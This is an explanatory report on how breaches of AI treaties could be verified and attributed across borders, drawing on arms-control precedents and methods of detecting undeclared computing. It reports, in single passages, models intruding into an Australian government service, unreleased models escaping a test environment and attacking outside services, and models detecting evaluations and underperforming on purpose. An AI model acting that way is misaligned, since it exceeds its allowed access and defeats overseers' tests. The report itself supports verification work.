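# International verification and forensic capacity for establishing AI treaty violations across borders

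## What would it mean to establish that an AI agreement was broken?

International verification means checking whether states keep to the limits they have agreed on. Its methods come mostly from arms control, where inspectors count missiles, take samples at chemical plants and check seals and cameras at nuclear sites. Verification for artificial intelligence is a young field. The hardware engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, dates its start to 2020, when researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for applying expertise in computer security, hardware and cryptography to the problem. Geography complicates verification more for AI than for missiles, which usually sit in the country that built or bought them. A company can train a model remotely on chips in a country where it has no office, and the people the model harms may live in a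 third country.

A government that accuses another of breaking an AI treaty needs to establish that a rule was broken, which people and organisations broke it, and that a state is responsible for their conduct. The evidence for one of these can be strong while the evidence for the others is missing. Satellite images might reveal a large undeclared data centre but not who uses it. Or investigators might find that the user is a company that deceived its own government, which leaves the state's responsibility open.

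In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to the US company OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion and reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The actor is therefore known, but Australia still could not show that the United States had broken an AI agreement, because no AI treaty covered the exercise and a private company's conduct does not normally count as its government's.

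### The basic terms

*Verification* means checking whether a party is keeping an agreed rule, usually by looking for violations. The party that must show it complies is the *prover*, and the party that checks is the *verifier*. In a treaty between equals, every state has both roles. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from both countries and elsewhere, describe the purpose of verification as giving each state good grounds for confidence that the others are complying, so that it can commit to more.

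*Forensics* means collecting, preserving and analysing traces after an event so that others can check the conclusion. This separates it from an intelligence briefing, which its audience has to take on trust. For AI, the traces might be server logs, payment records, the chips themselves or a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). To let others check the evidence, investigators keep a *chain of custody*, a record showing who held each piece and that nobody altered it. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before anyone makes a finding.

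*Attribution* has three meanings, and people slide between them easily.

- *Technical attribution* establishes from traces which machines, models and operators were involved.
- *Legal attribution* treats conduct as the act of a state under the rules of international law.
- *Political attribution* is a government's public accusation, which need not meet a legal standard.

A minister who announces that a foreign state was behind an incident has made a political attribution. She may have excellent technical evidence, or evidence she cannot publish, but she has not yet shown that the law treats the act as that state's. An accusation is enough for some purposes, but it is a poor basis for asking states with no stake in the dispute to impose a penalty.

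Evidence can come from *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote ways of watching another state. It can also come from *managed access*, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question being checked. The *joint body* is the shared institution that would investigate suspected violations if states created one.

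### What the rules might be, and what would break them

Nobody can establish a breach of an aim such as "develop AI safely", so Shih and colleagues devote part of their paper to how governance goals can be turned into concrete, checkable claims. Amodo gives three examples: that certain chips are running models but not training them, that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is using the agreed code and data. A treaty would contain rules that imply claims like these. Five kinds of rule are the most natural. Several involve *compute*, the chips and chip time used to train or run AI, which engineers often count in operations (FLOP).

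| Rule | What would count as a breach | What the treaty text has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Declare training runs above a compute threshold | A run passes the threshold and the party declares nothing, or declares something false | Which operations count, and when several runs add up to one |
| No hidden data centres | A facility above the agreed size operates without appearing on the party's list | Size, in chips or in electrical power, and whether linked sites count together |
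| Tests before release | A company releases a model that skipped or failed the tests, or swaps in a different model afterwards | Which tests, and whether use inside the company is "release" |
| Limits on research | A team does work of a forbidden kind, or automates its research beyond an agreed level | Where forbidden research ends and ordinary engineering begins |
| Incident reporting | A party learns of a serious incident and does not notify the others in time | What is serious, whose knowledge counts, and when the clock starts |

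The compute threshold looks like the most exact of these rules. Its precision is partly an illusion. The operations in a training run are roughly

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

Suppose companies must declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a company runs 40,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, the total is about 1.24 × 10²⁶ and the company should have declared the run, but at 30 percent the total is about 0.93 × 10²⁶ and no declaration was required. An inspector who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates still couldn't tell whether the company had broken the rule. The company could also legally avoid declaring the run by stopping after 45 days, saving the half-trained model and calling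 the rest a new run, unless the treaty requires successive stages of training the same model to be added together.

A ban on undeclared data centres avoids this difficulty, because the undeclared building is itself the violation, whatever the chips inside were doing. That is a good reason to include such a rule, even though the building itself is not the danger. The drawback is that a party can break the rule without doing anything dangerous, for instance by submitting its list of sites late, so the drafters would want to distinguish late declarations from concealment.

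If an agreement requires tests before release, "release" is hard to define. A company can use a model heavily for its own research for months before any customer sees it, and a rule that applies only at the point of sale would not cover that use. Amodo's example about tested models explicitly includes models that a company runs for its own AI research.

Limits on research are probably the hardest to define in a way that makes a violation provable, and the strictest proposals depend on them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other. A milder design from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would specify which kinds of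 automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to spreading existing capabilities. IFP wrote this as US policy, and no treaty uses it. If one did, a company would breach it only by crossing the threshold and then failing to move the resources. An accuser would have to prove both, and proving the second would require evidence of how the company divides up its own work.

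A duty to report incidents differs from the other obligations because a state breaches it by failing to act, and whether it has failed depends on what it knew. IFP reports that in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company HuggingFace. Under a treaty that required reporting within 24 hours, someone would have to decide whether the 24 hours began when an engineer saw the first odd log entry, when the company understood what had happened, or when the government heard. Each choice gives a different date for the breach, and the last would let a government avoid a breach by making sure it wasn't told.

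### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and no joint body exists. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have had little in writing to build on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of their new dialogue, cites only one concrete understanding between them on AI. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier official talks in Geneva in May 2024 led to a channel that ended after the change of US administration.

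On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text with 1,224 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. IFP later put the number of signatures at over 1,300. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague, and IFP similarly complains that "pacing" could cover many different policies. The letter is relevant to the question of breach mainly because the signatories acknowledged that the world does not yet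 have the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier. They asked for the means to make and enforce a rule but did not propose one.

Shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, which China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as one item. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely. The White House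 writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI", and it schedules the next exchange "by" November where Beijing has "in" November. Neither version sets any limits on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written before the White House released its version late on 25 September, reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began.

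The channel is the closest thing to a reporting duty, but it falls well short of one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, EconoTimes found, public statements still did not cover who would staff it, what counted as reportable or what should follow an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The gap also limits accountability, because if either country learned of a serious incident and did not report it, the other could complain but could not point to a term that had been broken.

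Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His remarks, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain two different rules: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In the Xinhua account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The account does not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in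 charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a shared principle, but neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account filled the gaps in the incident channel. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved. The two leaders were further apart on a treaty than their warm tone suggested. Trump used the occasion to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Some American analysts still see the dialogue as a place to start. IFP recommends that the US government use it to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth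 and to prepare verification measures well before there is an agreement to verify.

### The sample case

No such treaty exists, so this example is invented. States A, B and C belong to a treaty that requires each party to declare in advance any training run above 10²⁶ operations that takes place on its territory or that one of its companies carries out. A company with its headquarters in State A trains a new model on 40,000 chips in a data centre in State B. It rents the chips from a reseller in State C, which rents them from the data centre's owner, so the owner has no contract with the company. The run lasts 90 days and uses about 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations, and no state declares it. Some months later, another party to the treaty suspects that the run took place. All three states respond truthfully. State A says that it has no such data centre, State B says that its data centre served a foreign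 reseller, and State C says that neither the chips nor the model was ever on its territory.

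## What have earlier international investigators been able to prove?

Nobody has investigated anything like the sample case, but international investigators have worked on cases where the accused government lied, kept them out or was fighting a war. They have usually proved what happened, but have taken longer to identify the people who did it. Whether a state was held accountable has depended mostly on politics.

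### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reports of new attacks there. The mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to identify who used them. In March 2019, it concluded that a chemical attack had taken place in the town of Douma but did not assign blame, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

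There were good reasons to separate the question of whether an attack took place from the question of who was responsible. Chemists can often answer the first from soil, blood and metal fragments. Identifying the attacker requires evidence about flights, orders and front lines, and it means accusing a government whose permission the inspectors need to enter the country. There was also a diplomatic reason. According to *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, confirmed cases of use met accepted legal and technical standards of proof, but it was harder to write a conclusion about responsibility that governments could not go on debating indefinitely. Separate mandates kept that debate away from the chemical findings, but they also led to long periods in which an attack had been officially confirmed without anyone being officially accused.

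On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments behind chemical attacks in Syria. It could do so only where the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemical weapons had been used, or likely had been. The mechanism had a three-member panel and 23 staff, with offices in New York, The Hague and Damascus, according to the United Nations fact sheet *OPCW* (2018). In two years it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the armed group ISIL for two, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017). Its last report, on 26 October 2017, held the government responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and ISIL for the use of sulfur mustard at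 Umm Hawsh in September 2016.

Russia, Syria's ally, had voted for the mechanism in 2015. It ended it with three vetoes in less than a month.

- On 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun finding, Russia vetoed a one-year extension. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, Bolivia joined Russia in voting against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, as UN News (2017) reported.
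- On 16 November it vetoed another one-year extension. Eleven members were again in favour and Bolivia again against, while UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* lists China and Egypt as abstaining. A rival text that Russia backed got four votes and needed nine.
- On 17 November it vetoed a Japanese proposal for 30 more days, and the mechanism closed.

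Russian officials argued that the investigations needed substantial reform, according to *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017). Russia cast its first veto before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, so it could wait for the finding before deciding whether the mechanism should survive.

The OPCW's members then moved the job to the OPCW itself, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 their conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 and has published five reports. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020) reproduces passages from the first, published in April 2020. In them, the team identified an Su-22 aircraft of the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division, flying from Shayrat airbase, as the one that dropped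 a sarin bomb on southern Ltamenah at about six in the morning on 30 March 2017. The Syrian government did not recognise the team's authority, and the team cannot compel anyone to give it evidence.

The fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published on 21 January 2026, shows most clearly how investigators reach such a finding. It concerns chlorine released in the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The Fact-Finding Mission received the remains of a yellow gas cylinder in April 2017, and the OPCW kept them in storage from then on. Years later, chemists could still study the chloride in the cylinder's corroded interior, the effect of chlorine on its paint and the loss of zinc from its brass valve. They used the results to assess whether someone had staged the scene. The investigators combined this with 53 witness statements, satellite images, authenticated videos and more than 15,600 files.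 They concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase, under the control of a unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinder between 19:00 and 19:40. They also linked the gas to injuries to 35 people they could name.

The team also had full access to Syria for the first time, because President Assad had fled in December 2024 and the new authorities cooperated. But its mandate was only to establish facts. Only the OPCW's political bodies can decide that a member has broken the treaty, and courts decide individual guilt. According to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack*, Russia had previously blocked Security Council efforts to order an International Criminal Court investigation.

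The OPCW's main penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time it had done this to a member. It restored them on 9 July 2026. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) links the decision to the new government's openness, which had already led to the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Inspectors had been checking Syria's declarations since November 2013, but these munitions stayed hidden for more than twelve years, and a change of government did more to reveal them than any inspection technique.

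### Nuclear material in North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material, inspectors test the declaration, and a board of 35 governments decides whether the state has complied.

North Korea's agreement with the agency took effect on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it declared, among other things, that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990. Inspectors arrived the same month and took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process. Separating plutonium from spent fuel leaves waste with matching proportions of isotopes, so product and waste from one batch should agree. Chemists can also work out when the separation took place. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes the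 americium that has built up. After *t* years,

americium-241 atoms ÷ plutonium-241 atoms = e^(0.0485 × *t*) − 1,

which is about 5 percent after one year and 10 percent after two. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, the samples should all have pointed to one date.

The samples contradicted the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the mismatch between the declared plutonium and the waste suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. To find out how much, inspectors asked to see two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, which American satellite photographs had helped to identify, but North Korea refused. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general demanded a special inspection, a rarely used right to go beyond the declared sites, and North Korea refused that too. In a paper for a 1995 treaty conference, North Korea attributed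 the odd results to a solution from a basic experiment that had gone into the waste tank, and complained that the agency had turned unconfirmed "inconsistencies" into an established fact (United Nations, 1995).

On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspection, and the Security Council passed a resolution on 11 May. This work was fast and technically impressive, but it did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

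*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first breakthrough in Iran came in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work, and that the inspections that followed found violations. Samples played a larger part in the next round. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found uranium particles produced by human activity at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, three sites Iran had never declared (IAEA, 2025). The agency said a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, had undergone extensive "sanitization". Iran responded that sabotage or some other malicious act had contaminated the sites.

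By May 2025 the agency had concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) summarises the agency's findings, including that Turquzabad was used to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against, 11 members abstaining and two not voting (Jones, 2025, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*).

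The wording of that decision matters for an AI treaty. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases its finding of non-compliance on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time. It does not find that Iran was building a bomb, though it separately finds that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Iran had a legal duty to explain the uranium particles, and the board could establish that Iran had given no credible explanation without also establishing what the uranium was for.

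Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. They have not returned to any of the bombed sites since. The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, is for 13 June 2025, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. In November the board passed another resolution, and Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

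The board restated its position on 10 June 2026, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the board regretted Iran's failure to do anything in a year to remedy its non-compliance. In a confidential November report, the agency acknowledged that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the preceding quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency with the longest experience of this work can therefore lose track of material it had previously counted, simply because a state keeps inspectors out.

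### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. As in Syria, separate bodies investigated the cause and the culprits. The Dutch Safety Board, which does not assign blame, concluded in October 2015 that the warhead of a Russian-made Buk missile had exploded beside the cockpit. Some metal fragments in the wreckage and in the crew's bodies were shaped like bow ties, which pointed to a particular type of warhead.

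Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a Joint Investigation Team to find the people responsible for shooting down Flight MH17. Unlike the OPCW's investigators, each country's police could use ordinary criminal powers at home, and a national court was ready to hear the case. They could not search in Russia, and fighting restricted work at the crash site. Much of their evidence on the perpetrators came from intercepted telephone calls and from bystanders' photographs and videos of the missile launcher on the road. In May 2018 the team traced the launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

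On 29 July 2015 Russia vetoed a plan for an international tribunal. Eleven Council members had voted for it, and Angola, China and Venezuela had abstained. The Netherlands instead prosecuted four men in its own courts. On 17 November 2022 the judges convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in absentia, sentenced them to life imprisonment, and acquitted another Russian. The following February the team announced "strong indications" that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system, but it considered the evidence too weak for a prosecution and suspended its work.

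The verdict did not settle whether Russia was responsible as a state. In 2025, almost eleven years after the crash, the council of the UN's civil aviation agency found that Russia had broken international air law, and the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible for the downing. Investigators had identified individuals without entering the country that supplied the weapon, which is encouraging for an AI case.

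### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues describe it as relying on governments' commitments and voluntary sharing of information. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, ran a large secret weapons programme anyway, and defectors later exposed it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme could have been exposed much earlier. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect, and the formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to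 Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Outside scientists could then visit Sverdlovsk. In a 1994 paper, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Their main evidence, a list of addresses and a weather record, had existed for fifteen years, but no outsider had been entitled to collect it. Governments later tried to add verification to the convention. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed method because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI companies would raise the same objection.

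### How the IAEA judges a whole state

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss undeclared ones, so about once a year the IAEA also draws a conclusion about each state's nuclear programme as a whole, a process called State evaluation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that analysts use what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news, scientific papers, trade data and what other governments volunteer. They look for discrepancies between these sources. For example, if a state reports no enrichment research but its scientists publish papers on it, the state would have to explain the discrepancy even if every declared site had passed inspection.

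Some of the checking is arithmetic. For each facility analysts can calculate

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Because of measurement error, the balance rarely comes to exactly zero, but a large remainder needs an explanation. The 2025 resolution on Iran cites an unexplained amount of uranium in the balance after uranium metal experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. The agency could not determine whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside the agency's view.

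Krawec assessed whether 24 of the agency's tools could work for AI. Her most practical suggestion is an AI version of the agency's open-source database, which collects articles, announcements and other public material, is updated twice a day and tags entries by country and facility. Human analysts then confirm or discard the entries. The AI version could track model releases, patents, chip shipments and research collaborations, and independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible. She gives a low rating to confidential inventories of data centre hardware, the closest equivalent to the nuclear stocktake, because no international body has the power to demand them.

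The suggestion to compare overlapping sources is sound, but the sample case shows a weakness in organising them by country. Each IAEA analyst covers a portfolio of states. An analyst for State B would see a data centre with a foreign customer, and an analyst for State A would see a company with few chips at home, neither of which is suspicious by itself. Krawec's proposed database would also have tags for companies, models and hardware, which would be more useful here. An analyst could use them to notice that a company had released a model far beyond what its known chips could train, though there would be much less to find if the company kept the model secret.

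### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| Case | Access | Physical evidence | Other important evidence | Time until a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zeita, Syria | Full access only after the government fell | Gas cylinder, with its corrosion and paint | Witnesses, videos, satellite images, documents | 9 years 3 months after the attack |
| North Korea | Declared sites, but not two suspected waste stores | Plutonium and waste samples | Satellite photographs | 11 months after inspections began |
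| Iran's undeclared sites | Three sites visited in 2019 and 2020 | Uranium particles | Exiles' disclosures, Iran's failure to explain | About 6 years after the first particles |
| MH17 | Limited at the crash site, none in Russia | Missile fragments | Intercepted calls, bystanders' photographs and videos | 8 years 4 months to a criminal verdict |
| Soviet germ weapons | None until the 1990s | None that outsiders could collect in time | Defectors, later a map of victims | No treaty finding; Russia admitted it 17 years after the ban began |

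The North Korea case depended most on samples. Without the plutonium and waste samples, inspectors would have had no particular reason to doubt the country's declaration. The 2025 finding against Iran also began with particles, although the breach itself was a failure to cooperate. In Syria and the MH17 case, investigators identified the weapon mainly from physical remains, but they also needed witnesses, recordings and documents to establish who was responsible. Samples played almost no part in exposing the Soviet programme.

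AI investigators would find it harder to establish past activity from physical evidence than nuclear and chemical investigators have. Inspectors could find and count data centres and chips, but an ordinary chip has no equivalent of americium-241. Unless someone recorded the work as it happened, examining the chips in the sample case afterwards is unlikely to show whether the run had passed the treaty's threshold. The model's weights would be better evidence, but the company can copy them to another country in hours and delete the original. Uranium particles, by contrast, can survive a determined clean-up, and the Kafr Zeita cylinder was still useful as evidence nine years later.

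A sample of uranium or sarin stays the same when someone tests it, but Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent AI models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. An inspector who tests a seized model for a forbidden capability and finds nothing would therefore have to consider whether the model had underperformed on purpose.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and identified further limits to inspection. Chemical inspectors can check for a substance such as sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The chemical weapons treaty's inspection rules have largely held since 1997, whereas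 rules for AI would need constant revision because capabilities change every six to 24 months. Inspectors would not have to judge capabilities to enforce a simple rule such as the ban on undeclared data centres.

Evidence of who was responsible carries over better to AI. Investigators of an AI violation could look for contracts, payments, messages, login records and employees willing to talk, much as the MH17 team used phone calls and videos. A training run on rented chips might leave more such evidence than a missile launch, because several companies would need to keep records of the same 90 days. However, these records are easier to forge than physical evidence such as plutonium, and most belong to private companies that an international inspector has no automatic right to question.

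The political obstacles to verifying earlier treaties would all apply to AI treaties too. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. The chemical weapons treaty has faced political obstacles too. Any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of another, which Wasil and colleagues describe as impossible to refuse, yet no member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not invoke such rights when the violator is backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help only if states agreed in advance on what counts as unusual, and a powerful state could still refuse to let inspectors in.

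The duty to cooperate is probably the most useful part of the nuclear system to borrow. If an AI treaty required members to answer questions and open suspected sites, a state that refused would be in breach however it had used its chips, and investigators could prove the breach without a physical sample. In the sample case, State B would have to let inspectors into the data centre, and State C would have to obtain and hand over the reseller's customer records. State C could not comply if it had no legal power to demand those records, so the treaty would have to require members to pass laws granting that power before any investigation began.

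## How could inspectors detect forbidden or undeclared computing?

Access to a data centre is only a start. Inspectors who walk in will find thousands of identical chips and cannot tell by looking what the chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to check. They assume that everyone who owns or uses compute on a large scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips for several months, must declare both the chips and the work. Inspectors then need to confirm that:

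- the declarations describe the work truthfully;
- the work obeys the rules, for instance because the model passed the required tests;
- the declared clusters of chips did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has a large cluster outside the declarations.

If all four claims are true, nobody can have committed a large-scale violation. A method that helps check one claim may be useless for another. Satellite images can help find an undeclared cluster, but they can't show whether a known one trained a forbidden model. In the sample case, State B admits the data centre exists, so inspectors would be looking for undeclared work on a known cluster.

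### Finding data centres and chips

An AI data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually visible from above. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how that equipment varies with the size of the site, which they measure in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with what looks like ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

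The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not where it stops working. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than an open research project.

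Whether 10,000 is good enough depends on the rule. The sample case has a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10²⁴. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to an H100's, and averages 40 percent of it, a site would reach the two limits after these times:

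| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 289 days |

Satellite monitoring would therefore work fairly well for the higher limit, because a site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year to exceed it. It would do little for the lower limit, which 1,000 chips could exceed in a month. Even the higher limit is easier to evade than the table suggests if a company can split one training run among several small sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2025) assumes that splitting a run will reduce efficiency only slightly, and therefore calls for checks to cover small data centres too.

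Electricity records can add to the satellite evidence if the power company cooperates. Most buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's load stays high and flat. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, however, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Power data would help inspectors decide which of these to visit, but they would still have to go inside.

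*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, which are hard to find. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. For existing chips, they would start from the owners' declarations, visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. They would later check random samples against the register until the chips were destroyed. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use.

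Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for 25 clusters the size of the one in the sample case, although the chips presumably belong to many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding its chips.

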